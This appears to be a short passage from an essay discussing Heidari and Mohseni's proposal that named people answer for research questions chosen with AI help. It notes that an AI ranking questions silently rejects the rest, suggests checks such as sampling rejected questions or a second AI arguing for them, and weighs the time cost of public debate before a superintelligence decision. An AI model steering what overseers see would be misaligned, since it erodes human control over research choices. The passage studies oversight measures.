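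Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a question or just took the first one on the AI's list, so Heidari and Mohseni want a named person to be responsible for each choice and able to explain it. This may not be enough if the AI also decides what people see. A committee that picks one question from an AI's top ten has let the AI reject every question not on that list. The committee could ask to see a random sample of the rejected questions, or have a second AI argue for them.

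The hardest objection to public debate about which question to study is that it takes time. If a decision about superintelligence is only a year away, months of debate could use up the time needed to answer the question. Heidari and Mohseni would let research go ahead without human understanding when the stakes are exceptional and a faster result could save many lives, but only if people democratically decide to make the exception.
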